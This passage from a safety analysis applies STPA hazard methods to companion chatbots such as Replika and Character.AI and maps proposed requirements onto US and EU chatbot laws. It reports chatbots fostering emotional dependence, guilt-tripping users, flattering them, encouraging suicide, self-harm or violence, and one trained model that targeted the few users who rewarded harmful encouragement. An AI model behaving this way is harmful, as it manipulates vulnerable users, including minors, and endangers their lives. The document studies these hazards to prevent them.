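Many of the positive posts praised Replika strongly. Several people who had been suicidal wrote that talking to it had helped them significantly, and one called it a lifeline. Lonely users had generally been lonely before they used the app, and some thought it had improved their social skills.

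The researchers called the harmful pattern emotional dependence because people wanted to keep using Replika even when it made them feel worse. They thought it resembled dependence on a human partner more than a technology habit, since users also tried to look after the companion. Replika often told people that it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about neglecting a companion and pictured the companion sitting by her phone. Another felt extreme guilt about having "raised" a depressed Replika but could not delete it, because it was their best friend.

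Laestadius and colleagues also found screenshots in which Replika encouraged suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. One user who was close to self-harm and had no "real people" to talk to turned to Replika for help and found that its replies made things worse. H-1 was visible in public posts at least 17 months before Character.AI launched.

The findings about updates matter most for Luka. Distraught posts increased whenever Replika had a significant software update. One user thought "even their Replika" hated them until they read on the forum that the software had changed. The worst disruption came in late 2020, when Luka moved many free features into the paid version. People who could not afford it wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

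So Luka had already seen a smaller version of the February 2023 removal more than two years earlier. The study came out on 22 December 2022, six weeks before the removal, and Luka's staff may not have read it by then. But the posts had been public since they were written, on the main forum for the company's product. Of the four hazards, H-4 at Replika had the best evidence before the harm occurred.

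The study cannot show how common any of this was. The search terms selected posts about mental health, so the split of 218 to 144 does not represent Replika's users in general. Most posts also described a single moment in someone's life, so it is hard to tell how the dependence developed. STPA does not require this information, because the analyst only has to establish that a hazard can occur and lead to a loss.

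Character Technologies might have replied that Replika's users were a special case, since its own characters were for entertainment. That view would have been reasonable in September 2022, but it became harder to defend once the company could see in its logs that people were returning to the same character every night.

### The Belgian death

Hazard analysis should continue after launch, when new evidence can change it. In March 2023, the press reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after talking to a character on Chai. Henry Fraser, who teaches law at Queensland University of Technology, describes Chai as Character.AI's main competitor and recalls that Chai said it was working its "hardest to minimise harm".

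The press report gave a rival company good reason to check how its own characters responded when a user talked about suicide, even though such a report cannot establish that the chatbot caused the man's death. The company could have found out within a day by using test accounts.

By the time Sewell downloaded the app, Character Technologies could have read about emotional dependence on Replika, the distress over Luka's removal and a death linked to a similar product. The company told CNN in October 2024 that it had introduced numerous safety measures over the previous six months, so the first of these would have come about a year after the Belgian report. The case that the company should have acted is therefore stronger for the spring of 2023 than for the launch.

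### Does STPA find such flaws in practice?

Even though the evidence existed, an STPA team might not have used it well. Leveson describes what she considers the most scientific comparison between STPA and HAZOP, an older method of searching a design for deviations from its intended operation.

The comparison used the part of a fertiliser plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team analysed the system and produced 436 actions. They missed the need to close one gas supply valve when another unit, the methanator, shut down automatically. After the plant went into operation, this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire.

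A second team then applied STPA to the same system, using only information from before the plant opened. This team had less than half the people and time of the first, knew the system less well, and had not been told about the fire. According to Leveson, only the STPA results anticipated the fire's causes and the later corrective actions.

Each part of the plant could work as designed, but nobody had specified what one part should do when another stopped. Some of the flaws at Character.AI are similar. For example, a filter can correctly block a chatbot's reply about suicide while nothing keeps a helpline on the screen afterwards.

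Leveson developed STPA, so her summary is not neutral, and John Thomas, who wrote the handbook with her, appears to be an author of the original study. A bigger problem is that the researchers picked a plant where a HAZOP had already missed a flaw, so STPA could not do worse than the HAZOP on that flaw. A fairer sample would include plants where the HAZOP had caught the flaw and there was no fire. Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is hard to judge how many unnecessary ones came with the right one.

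She acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Each of three groups of seven students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each system.

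| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of types of requirement found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA performed best, but its users still missed more than half of the requirements that all the groups found combined. The full number of requirements is unknown, so the true share they found may be lower. The participants were students with little experience of safety analysis, and experts would presumably do better.

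Experts can disagree with each other about risks, and their own repeated analyses can differ. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) tested STPA and two other systems-based methods. STPA identified the most risks, but analysts' results were only weakly to moderately consistent when they repeated their own analyses, and only weakly to moderately accurate in predicting risks. The three methods did not differ significantly in consistency or accuracy.

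CAST, used for the Character.AI case, has a similar record. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Hulme and Stanton), 30 expert analysts spent a total of 180 hours analyzing accidents. Agreement was weak to moderate for all three methods tested, though different analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST. The hazard lists in this reference come from a single analysis, and a second analyst would probably produce noticeably different ones.

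The easiest remedy may be to have several people do the analysis separately and combine their lists of hazards. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, found that individuals using a related method performed poorly, but that pooling their analyses improved the results significantly. Experts also reviewed the apparent false alarms and judged some of them to be credible risks.

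STPA can also miss hazards when the analyst's diagram is too simple. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared the standard method with an extended version that also covers how developers build a machine-learning system and what its internal parts do. The standard version found only some of the hazards. The extended version took longer, and its creators ran the comparison. An analyst who drew a companion chatbot as one box, with no training team above it, could easily miss the engagement reward.

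*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) summarises the best evidence from a software company, a pilot study at Google. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was also made after the incidents, and the study concerned the reliability of a service, not its effects on people's minds.

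Together, these studies support STPA as a good way to identify possible hazards, especially where software and people interact. They do not justify confidence that any single team would have found all seven UCAs that follow from the design alone.

### What a HAZOP of the conversation would have caught

Primatech, a safety consultancy, explains that a HAZOP team divides a process into parts and applies guide words such as No, More and Less to what the designers intended for each. The team then looks for causes, consequences and safeguards. In a chemical plant, combining "More" with "pressure" might lead the team to consider a burst vessel. The guide words also work for conversations, even though they have no physical pressure to measure.

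| Guide word and intention | Deviation | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No help in a crisis | The chatbot continues the story when a user mentions suicide | H-1 |
| More time | The user chats for far longer than the designers expected | H-2 |
| More intimacy | A friendly chat with a teenager becomes sexual | H-3 |
| Less warmth | A devoted partner turns cold overnight | H-4 |

A HAZOP could therefore have found some version of all four hazards. It is less effective at finding hazards that arise when the system works as designed. If the company wants long conversations and its reward model produces them, "more time" may look like success. A character whose creator wrote her to be possessive is also working as intended when she asks for loyalty.

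Leveson reports that the HAZOP at the fertiliser plant was weakest at identifying flaws in the intended design, missing feedback and conflicts between controllers. Companion services have all of these problems. STPA requires the analyst to draw each control and feedback path, whereas a HAZOP team has to notice the gaps unprompted.

A good HAZOP team might have identified the hazards before launch. If asked why a user would spend "more time" than expected, a team member could well have mentioned the reward model. For a small company in 2022 that would not have carried out an STPA, an afternoon of HAZOP with three guide words would have been much better than no analysis.

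### Hindsight

The most serious objection is that warnings are easier to recognise after the event. The dated list of evidence above was chosen with hindsight, since it consists of warnings that turned out to matter. Much of the discussion of language models in 2021 was about toxic language, bias and false information, so a company that read all of it might have worked on those problems first.

CAST partly guards against hindsight bias because it requires analysts to explain why decisions made sense at the time. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* summarises this bias as "should have, could have, would have". One of its examples is a Comair flight that crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from the wrong runway, which was too short. Building work had changed the taxi route, the crew's chart did not show the change, and nobody had told them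 about it, so the mistake was not simply carelessness, as it might seem.

This approach makes an analyst fairer to the people involved, but it does not stop the analyst from choosing convenient evidence. Erik Hollnagel and Fiona Macleod argue in the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2019) that investigators construct causes after the fact and that "What You Look For Is What You Find". They include STAMP among the models that shape what investigators find. The first international report on the 1986 Chernobyl accident blamed the operators, but a 1992 revision gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

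Anyone who looks for missing feedback will find some in almost any organisation, including those that have never had an accident. Hollnagel and Macleod recommend also studying what normally goes right. For a companion service, that would mean finding out how most heavy users avoid dependence, which an analysis based only on lawsuits and complaints cannot show.

The cut-off dates reduce hindsight bias a little, and seven of the 14 UCAs need no evidence from the cases, which also helps. But the person who did the sorting knew the outcome. A blind test is no longer practical because almost any analyst interested in chatbots has heard of Character.AI.

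A better test would have several teams analyse new companion products at launch, deposit their findings with a third party, and compare them with complaints and incidents three years later. The test should include products that caused no trouble, to show how often the method gives false alarms. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a similar comparison, between the causes that a method identifies and the hazards reported over a system's lifetime.

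### Choosing the losses

Analysts using STPA derive hazards from the losses they list, so they will not derive any from a loss they leave out. For example, in *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) examined text-to-image software. After workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who developed or evaluated such systems, they chose six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. They did not list psychological harm to users, although their analysis did uncover other social and ethical risks.

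That choice may have been sensible for artists' tools. But if Character Technologies had consulted its founders and keenest users in 2022, they might well have listed the loss of immersion but not the loss of offline friendships. In that analysis, a helpline message in the middle of a story would be an unsafe control action.

The remedy is to let other people help choose the losses. Clinicians, parents and former users would probably have named L-2 and L-3 quickly. Death would be on almost any list, and H-1 can be derived from it alone. A company would be most likely to omit L-4, the loss of a valued relationship, although in Replika's case the forum posts of late 2020 were a strong reason to include it.

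### Long lists without probabilities

Rismani and colleagues found 22 UCAs for just four control actions in training data preparation. If each of the eight controllers in the companion control structure had only three control actions, the four categories would give 96 combinations to examine. Since STPA leaves out likelihood, a manager with limited staff and a launch date may reasonably ask which unsafe ones to fix first.

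Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could have ranked the hazards before launch, but the ranking would have depended on a guess about likelihood. In FMEA, the analyst scores each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three scores. Suppose a team in 2022 had scored a chatbot's failure to help a suicidal user at 10 for severity and 8 for difficulty of detection. A likelihood of 2 would have produced a total of 160, while a likelihood of 6 would have produced 480. No company had published data that the team could have used to choose between the two.

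Severity and the cost of a fix are more useful guides when there is no good data on likelihood. Many UCAs also share a remedy. A reliable age check would help prevent five of the 14, and a persistent route to human help would address several more. The analysis need not take long, since the lead analyst in the text-to-image study spent only 10 to 12 hours on each part. Once a service is running, its operator can start to replace guesses about likelihood with measurements.

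### Identifying a hazard and launching anyway

A company can correctly identify a hazard and still release the product. During early testing of GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI noticed that some people spoke to it as if they had an emotional connection. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports one example, "This is our last day together". OpenAI publicly acknowledged that a human-like voice could promote attachment, but it still released the voice mode. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice.

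Releasing the voice mode was not necessarily wrong, because attachment alone is not a hazard and many people liked the feature. But the remark clearly suggests the need for SC-4, the constraint on abrupt changes. An STPA would have used it to raise a question for whoever later planned the withdrawal.

STPA cannot make managers act on the hazards it identifies. Character.AI's founders wanted to launch as fast as they could, and a longer list of hazards might not have changed their minds. A written analysis would at least have given a worried employee specific hazards to point to, and investigators a record of what managers knew. A company's lawyers may see that record as a reason not to commission the analysis.

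## Turning the unsafe actions into requirements, tests and laws

To act on a list of hazards, a manager needs to know what to build and how to check it. In STPA, analysts turn each loss scenario into a safety requirement. Rismani and colleagues argue that the resulting chain also connects each harm to someone who can reduce it, so the table below names an owner for each hazard. Like the earlier tables, it is an original application of STPA, and its numbers are illustrative.

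| | H-1: Crisis without human help | H-2: Growing reliance | H-3: Minor in a romantic exchange | H-4: Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control action | The reply selector provides a reply that prolongs the chat, with no route to human help, when the user is in crisis | The chatbot provides a plea to stay when the user's reliance is growing and their offline support is shrinking | The chatbot provides romantic replies when the user is a minor | Management removes a feature without notice when an adult depends on the companion |
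| Loss scenario | The service detects distress, but the selector still ranks replies by predicted engagement | A creator wrote a jealous character, and the company tested it only in short chats | A child gave a false birth date, and a later remark about being 14 never reached the age setting | Reviewers checked that the new filter worked, but not who would feel they had lost someone |
| Requirement | While a distress flag is on, no reply-selection score may rise with predicted session length, and a helpline stays on screen | No character may plead with a user who says goodbye, or discourage them from seeing other people | If a user mentions being under 18, romantic replies stop at once and resume only after a second age check | If over 5% of users in a trial say the companion now feels like someone else, existing users can keep the old version for 60 days |
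| Test before release | Raise the predicted session length, hold everything else fixed, and check that no score goes up | Say goodbye 1,000 times as users with few friends | Open adult accounts, mention being 14 in 200 different ways, and check the next reply | Compare volunteers who get the change with others who get a sham update |
| Leading indicator | More than 10% of referred users need a third referral within a week | Signs of dependence are 0.3 percentage points more common than in a comparison group | More than 1 in 1,000 accounts that passed the age check later mention being under 18 | The cash set aside for closing down no longer covers 60 days of service |
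| Owner | Model training team | Moderation team | Moderation team | Company management |

### Making the requirements checkable

Suppose a selector scores each draft reply by adding its helpfulness, H, to the predicted chance that the user keeps talking, E, multiplied by a weight, w:

S = H + wE

The next table returns to the woman who wrote to her companion at one in the morning. The helpfulness scores are invented.

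| Candidate reply | H | E | S if w = 1 | S if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests ringing her sister | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Tells her to get some sleep | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Asks what her mother said | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| "She doesn't see you the way I do." | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

When w is 1, the app asks what her mother said, and when w is 0, it suggests ringing her sister. The requirement is that w must not exceed zero while the distress flag is on. A tester can check this without knowing w by raising E and seeing whether S rises.

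An app can pass this test and still favour engaging replies, because a helpfulness score learned from users' ratings can favour them too, much as OpenAI's thumbs-up signal favoured flattery. A second test therefore compares the drafts with the replies the app sends. If a quarter of the drafts mention a person the user could contact, at least a quarter of the sent replies should too.

For H-2, if testers say goodbye 1,000 times and no character pleads with them, the true rate of pleading is very probably below 3 in 1,000. But Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that encouraged harmful behaviour almost only in the 2% of users who rewarded it. A random sample of 1,000 simulated users would include about 20 such users, and 20 clean results are still compatible with a rate as high as 14% among them. Testers should therefore simulate vulnerable users far more often than a random sample would.

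The H-3 requirement triggers a second age check rather than a ban, because an adult might say "I'm 14" in a story. The tests should include accounts created before Luka added its age gate at registration, because the gate would have missed them.

The H-4 trial needs a sham update because people can suspect a change when there is none, as some participants in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment may have done. Volunteers must be able to return to their old companion at once. An urgent child-safety fix cannot wait for a trial, so the company should apply it immediately to accounts whose users' ages it has not verified and follow the normal process for other accounts.

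### Leading indicators

A pre-release test depends on assumptions that may later become false. Leveson recommends writing these assumptions down, choosing a measurement that would show each one weakening, and deciding in advance what value requires action and who must act. She calls these measurements assumption-based leading indicators. At Moerdijk, a record of the catalyst's changing composition would have shown the company that its old tests no longer applied.

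The H-1 indicator checks the assumption that referrals work. A user who needs a third referral within a week probably didn't get help from the first two. The H-4 indicator is financial because a company can promise 60 days of service only if it can pay for them. Character Technologies' bankruptcy makes this a practical concern. Knox and colleagues suggest insurance that would keep the servers running, or contracts that require the company to release its code.

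For H-2, the assumption is that reliance levels off. In the small model of the loop, it does so only if dependence fades faster than use rebuilds it. A company cannot measure those rates directly, but it could count the users who show both of these signs:

- at least two attempts to stop within three months, such as deleting the app, each followed by a return within a week
- less contact with friends and family than three months earlier, by the user's own account

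Some people would show both signs whatever the company did. The threshold should therefore be based on a comparison between ordinary users and a randomly chosen group for whom the company has switched off the engagement reward. Suppose a service has a million users, with 50,000 in this group, and 2% of the group show both signs. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.13 percentage points, so a share of 2.3% among everyone else would indicate a real difference. Management would then have to switch the reward off for all users until it had found the cause.

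The indicator works only if enough people answer the question about friends. If only one in ten did, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.4 points, so a threshold of 0.3 would be useless. Choosing 0.3 also involves a judgement about how much added dependence is tolerable, which no published data can settle.

### What the published tests measure

JCOTS describes a 2025 study that tested 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants in simulated teenage health crises, including suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use.

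| Result | General assistants | Companions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an appropriate response | Over 80% | 22.2% |
| Recognised the need for clinical help | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Had an explicit policy on self-harm | 100% | 46.7% |

The samples were small, but the gap is too large to dismiss. If each chatbot faced each of the three crises once, 22.2% would be 10 of 45 conversations. The results also show that the better performance was technically possible in 2025, since companions and assistants run on similar models.

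Evidence from long, real conversations is also discouraging. A 2026 study cited by JCOTS analysed more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that heavy chatbot use had severely harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. When users expressed thoughts of violence towards others, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. These figures can't be used to infer rates for ordinary users because the participants were selected for having come to harm.

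The tests described earlier cover boundary-keeping (the goodbye audit), crisis replies (OpenAI's difficult conversations) and companionship-seeking (the overreliance detectors). JCOTS also reports a trial with a representative sample of 3,000 people, in which talking to an uncritically affirming AI made later conversations with humans feel like more effort. Participants were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. A company could run a similar trial to test whether its own product makes talking to people feel harder.

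None of these tests follows users long enough to show whether a product satisfies SC-2, the limit on growing reliance. None takes users through an actual change or shutdown, so they don't test SC-4. Testers can pose as children to check SC-3, but the replies don't show how many real children have passed the age check. JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, so outsiders often have to rely on what companies choose to publish.

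### What the law requires

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year and warns of increasingly fragmented duties. According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count 12 states with laws on companion chatbots in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

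The table maps the main rules onto the hazards.

| Rule | Control action required | Feedback to the regulator | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 (in force) | Refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services; remind known minors to take breaks | A yearly count of referrals, from July 2027 | H-2, H-4 and much of H-3 |
| New York's first companion law (in force) | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users; remind users that they are not talking to a human | No regular reports | H-2, H-3, H-4 |
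| California's Adam's Law (signed September 2026) | Establish users' ages or protect everyone as a minor; assess risks to children | Independent audits | H-2 and H-4 for adults |
| New York's law on minors (from January 2027) | Withhold twelve features from minors | Complaints from the public | H-4, and H-2 for adults |
| The usual template in other states | Disclosures, crisis referrals, extra limits for minors | Often yearly reports | H-4, and most of H-2 for adults |
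| EU AI Act | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | None specific to companions | Most of all four |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry (2025) | Answer the commission's questions | The companies' answers | All four |

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), enacted as SB 243, mainly addresses H-1. To offer a companion, operators must have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The law's protection for minors is narrow. For users they know are under 18, operators must take reasonable measures to prevent the companion from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct, so a romance conducted entirely in text could comply.

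The referral count will be hard to interpret. A company that reports 10,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one that reports 1,000, or a better detector, or more users overall. The final law leaves out two requirements from an earlier version of the bill, which an analysis for the California Legislature describes. Companies would also have had to report how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, and independent auditors would have checked their compliance.

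New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal expressions, and a referral to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours.

SB 243's extra protections for minors apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Adam's Law removes that incentive by requiring operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone a minor's protections, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* lists further duties, including documented risk assessments and default settings that only a parent can change. The bills signed in September also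 limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

The EU's position is less clear. Article 50 of the AI Act requires disclosure that a chatbot is artificial. Knox and colleagues find that companions might also count as emotion-recognition systems, which would bring risk-management duties, or as general-purpose models, which would bring fewer duties. Article 5 bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but it would be hard to apply to reliance that builds up over months without anyone intending it. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, 2027) argues that the Act as a whole is poorly suited to such harms. The Italian order against Replika used data protection law rather than the Act.

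In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI but not Luka, to explain how they evaluate companions' safety, limit harm to children and inform parents of the risks. An inquiry improves the regulator's process model but doesn't require companies to change their products. Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, although the House had approved a bill with provisions for crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

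### Engagement rewards and abrupt withdrawal

SB 243 almost covered H-2. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required companies to prevent engagement-maximising strategies that manipulate users emotionally, but the final text does not mention engagement.

New York's new law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), forbids companion chatbots from giving minors replies that optimise engagement at the expense of the product's safety guardrails. This rule has an obvious gap, because a company with no guardrail against growing reliance can encourage reliance without breaking it. But the law also bans emotional appeals, flattery and encouragement to self-isolate, and these bans would stop much of what contributes to H-2 in teenagers. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that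 violations could lead to damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot.

Two of the law's bans could make H-1 worse. From January, a companion cannot use what a minor said about their mental health more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session. On a literal reading, it would have to ignore last week's conversation about suicide. It also cannot ask unprompted questions about the minor's emotions, which could rule out checking the next day whether they had contacted anyone. The state attorney general can issue rules under the law and should use them to exempt crisis detection and follow-up.

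SB 243, New York's laws and the template described by JCOTS include no duty about changing or ending a companion. New York's law on minors may even cause H-4. LaCasse points out in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have only about nine weeks to prepare between the signing and the law taking effect. A 15-year-old who has confided in a companion for a year could find on New Year's Day that it no longer remembers their troubles or claims any relationship with them. The law does not require the company to warn them first.

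An unsuccessful Virginia bill addressed H-2 more directly. It would have required companies to identify users of any age who were becoming emotionally dependent and to reduce the risks. The attorney general would also have received a report within 15 days of any known death, suicide attempt or psychiatric emergency linked to a chatbot, much sooner than a yearly count would provide. However, companies could not have reliably met the duty to identify dependent users, because detectors recognise dependence poorly.

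### Locks and blocks

*Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) argues that regulators rely too heavily on "locks and blocks", meaning age gates that keep some people out and filters that stop some replies. It compares SB 243 and New York's first law with an Australian online safety code and OpenAI's policies. Filters cannot stop harm that builds up through replies that are each acceptable on their own. Reminders that the chatbot is not human are easy to add and may help a few people, but many users already know this and become attached anyway.

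Fraser and colleagues prefer measures that move a user out of a harmful relationship and towards something safer, such as a less emotional model, a parent or an emergency service. They consider OpenAI's policies the most advanced in this respect, but nobody outside the company can enforce them or see how well they work. They rate the Australian code best for accountability, since it requires complaint systems, yearly compliance reports and dedicated safety staff, with fines of up to A$49.9 million. (Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the Australian regulator, which the paper discloses.)

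New York's law on minors came after their comparison. Most of its twelve bans target the relationship itself, so the criticism is weaker for children, but it still largely holds for adults.

Their remedy is a general duty of care, which would require companies to prevent foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. This duty could cover an abrupt withdrawal even if legislators had never considered one. But a company cannot test for "care", and Fraser and colleagues expect companies to demand more precise rules. The UK began with a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with a list of fairly specific ones. The law could combine the two approaches by imposing the general duty and requiring companies to show how they meet it for each hazard. The regulator could then object if a company omitted a hazard, as well as if it failed a test.

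### The case against heavier rules

The most immediate harm is the loss of privacy, because age checks apply to adults as well as children. New York has reduced this harm by requiring companies to delete age data immediately and to offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company. The Virginia bill would have been more intrusive, because it would have required companies to look for dependence by monitoring the feelings of adults who had not asked for it.

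Adults may also reasonably want what these rules restrict. Teo and colleagues point out that a companion with no human qualities would fail at its purpose, and that most documented interactions are harmless. In the US, people may have a constitutional right to receive a chatbot's output, though JCOTS says it is too early to tell whether companies will challenge the state laws on that ground. The objection that adults may want these features is strongest against bans on chatbot warmth or romance with consenting adults. It is weak against SC-4, because advance notice of a change gives adults more control over the relationship.

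Broad rules can remove benefits along with harms. New York's law bars a chatbot from suggesting to a minor that it is a fictional or real human character. Read literally, that would stop a general chatbot from playing Julius Caesar for a history student. In a survey cited by JCOTS, nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills practised with them in real relationships, though this is self-reported. Other benefits may fade. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, depression and anxiety had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

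The companies raising such objections also have products to protect. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that technology firms are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after industry obtained changes, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

### Do the safeguards work?

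There is little evidence so far on whether these measures work. JCOTS calls the available policy solutions untested, and California's first referral counts are not due until after July 2027. Those counts will show how often companies displayed a helpline but won't measure how often people called it.

The evidence on voluntary safeguards is mixed. OpenAI's own tests showed better crisis replies after its 2025 update, and general assistants outperformed companions in the simulated teenage crises. But fewer than a quarter of the companions' responses in that study were appropriate, even though nearly half of the companions had a self-harm policy. Common Sense Media rates the chatbots of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI as "high risk" or "unacceptable risk" despite the protections each company has added for minors.

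Because state laws differ, researchers could test whether they work. Nine states will start enforcing companion laws in 2027, while others will have none. Researchers could compare emergency visits for self-harm among teenagers in the two groups before and after the laws take effect, although companion use may cause too few of these visits for a change to be detectable. In a more sensitive study, they would ask companion users in each state whether they had sought human help after a referral, how many hours they spent with the companion, and how often they saw their friends.
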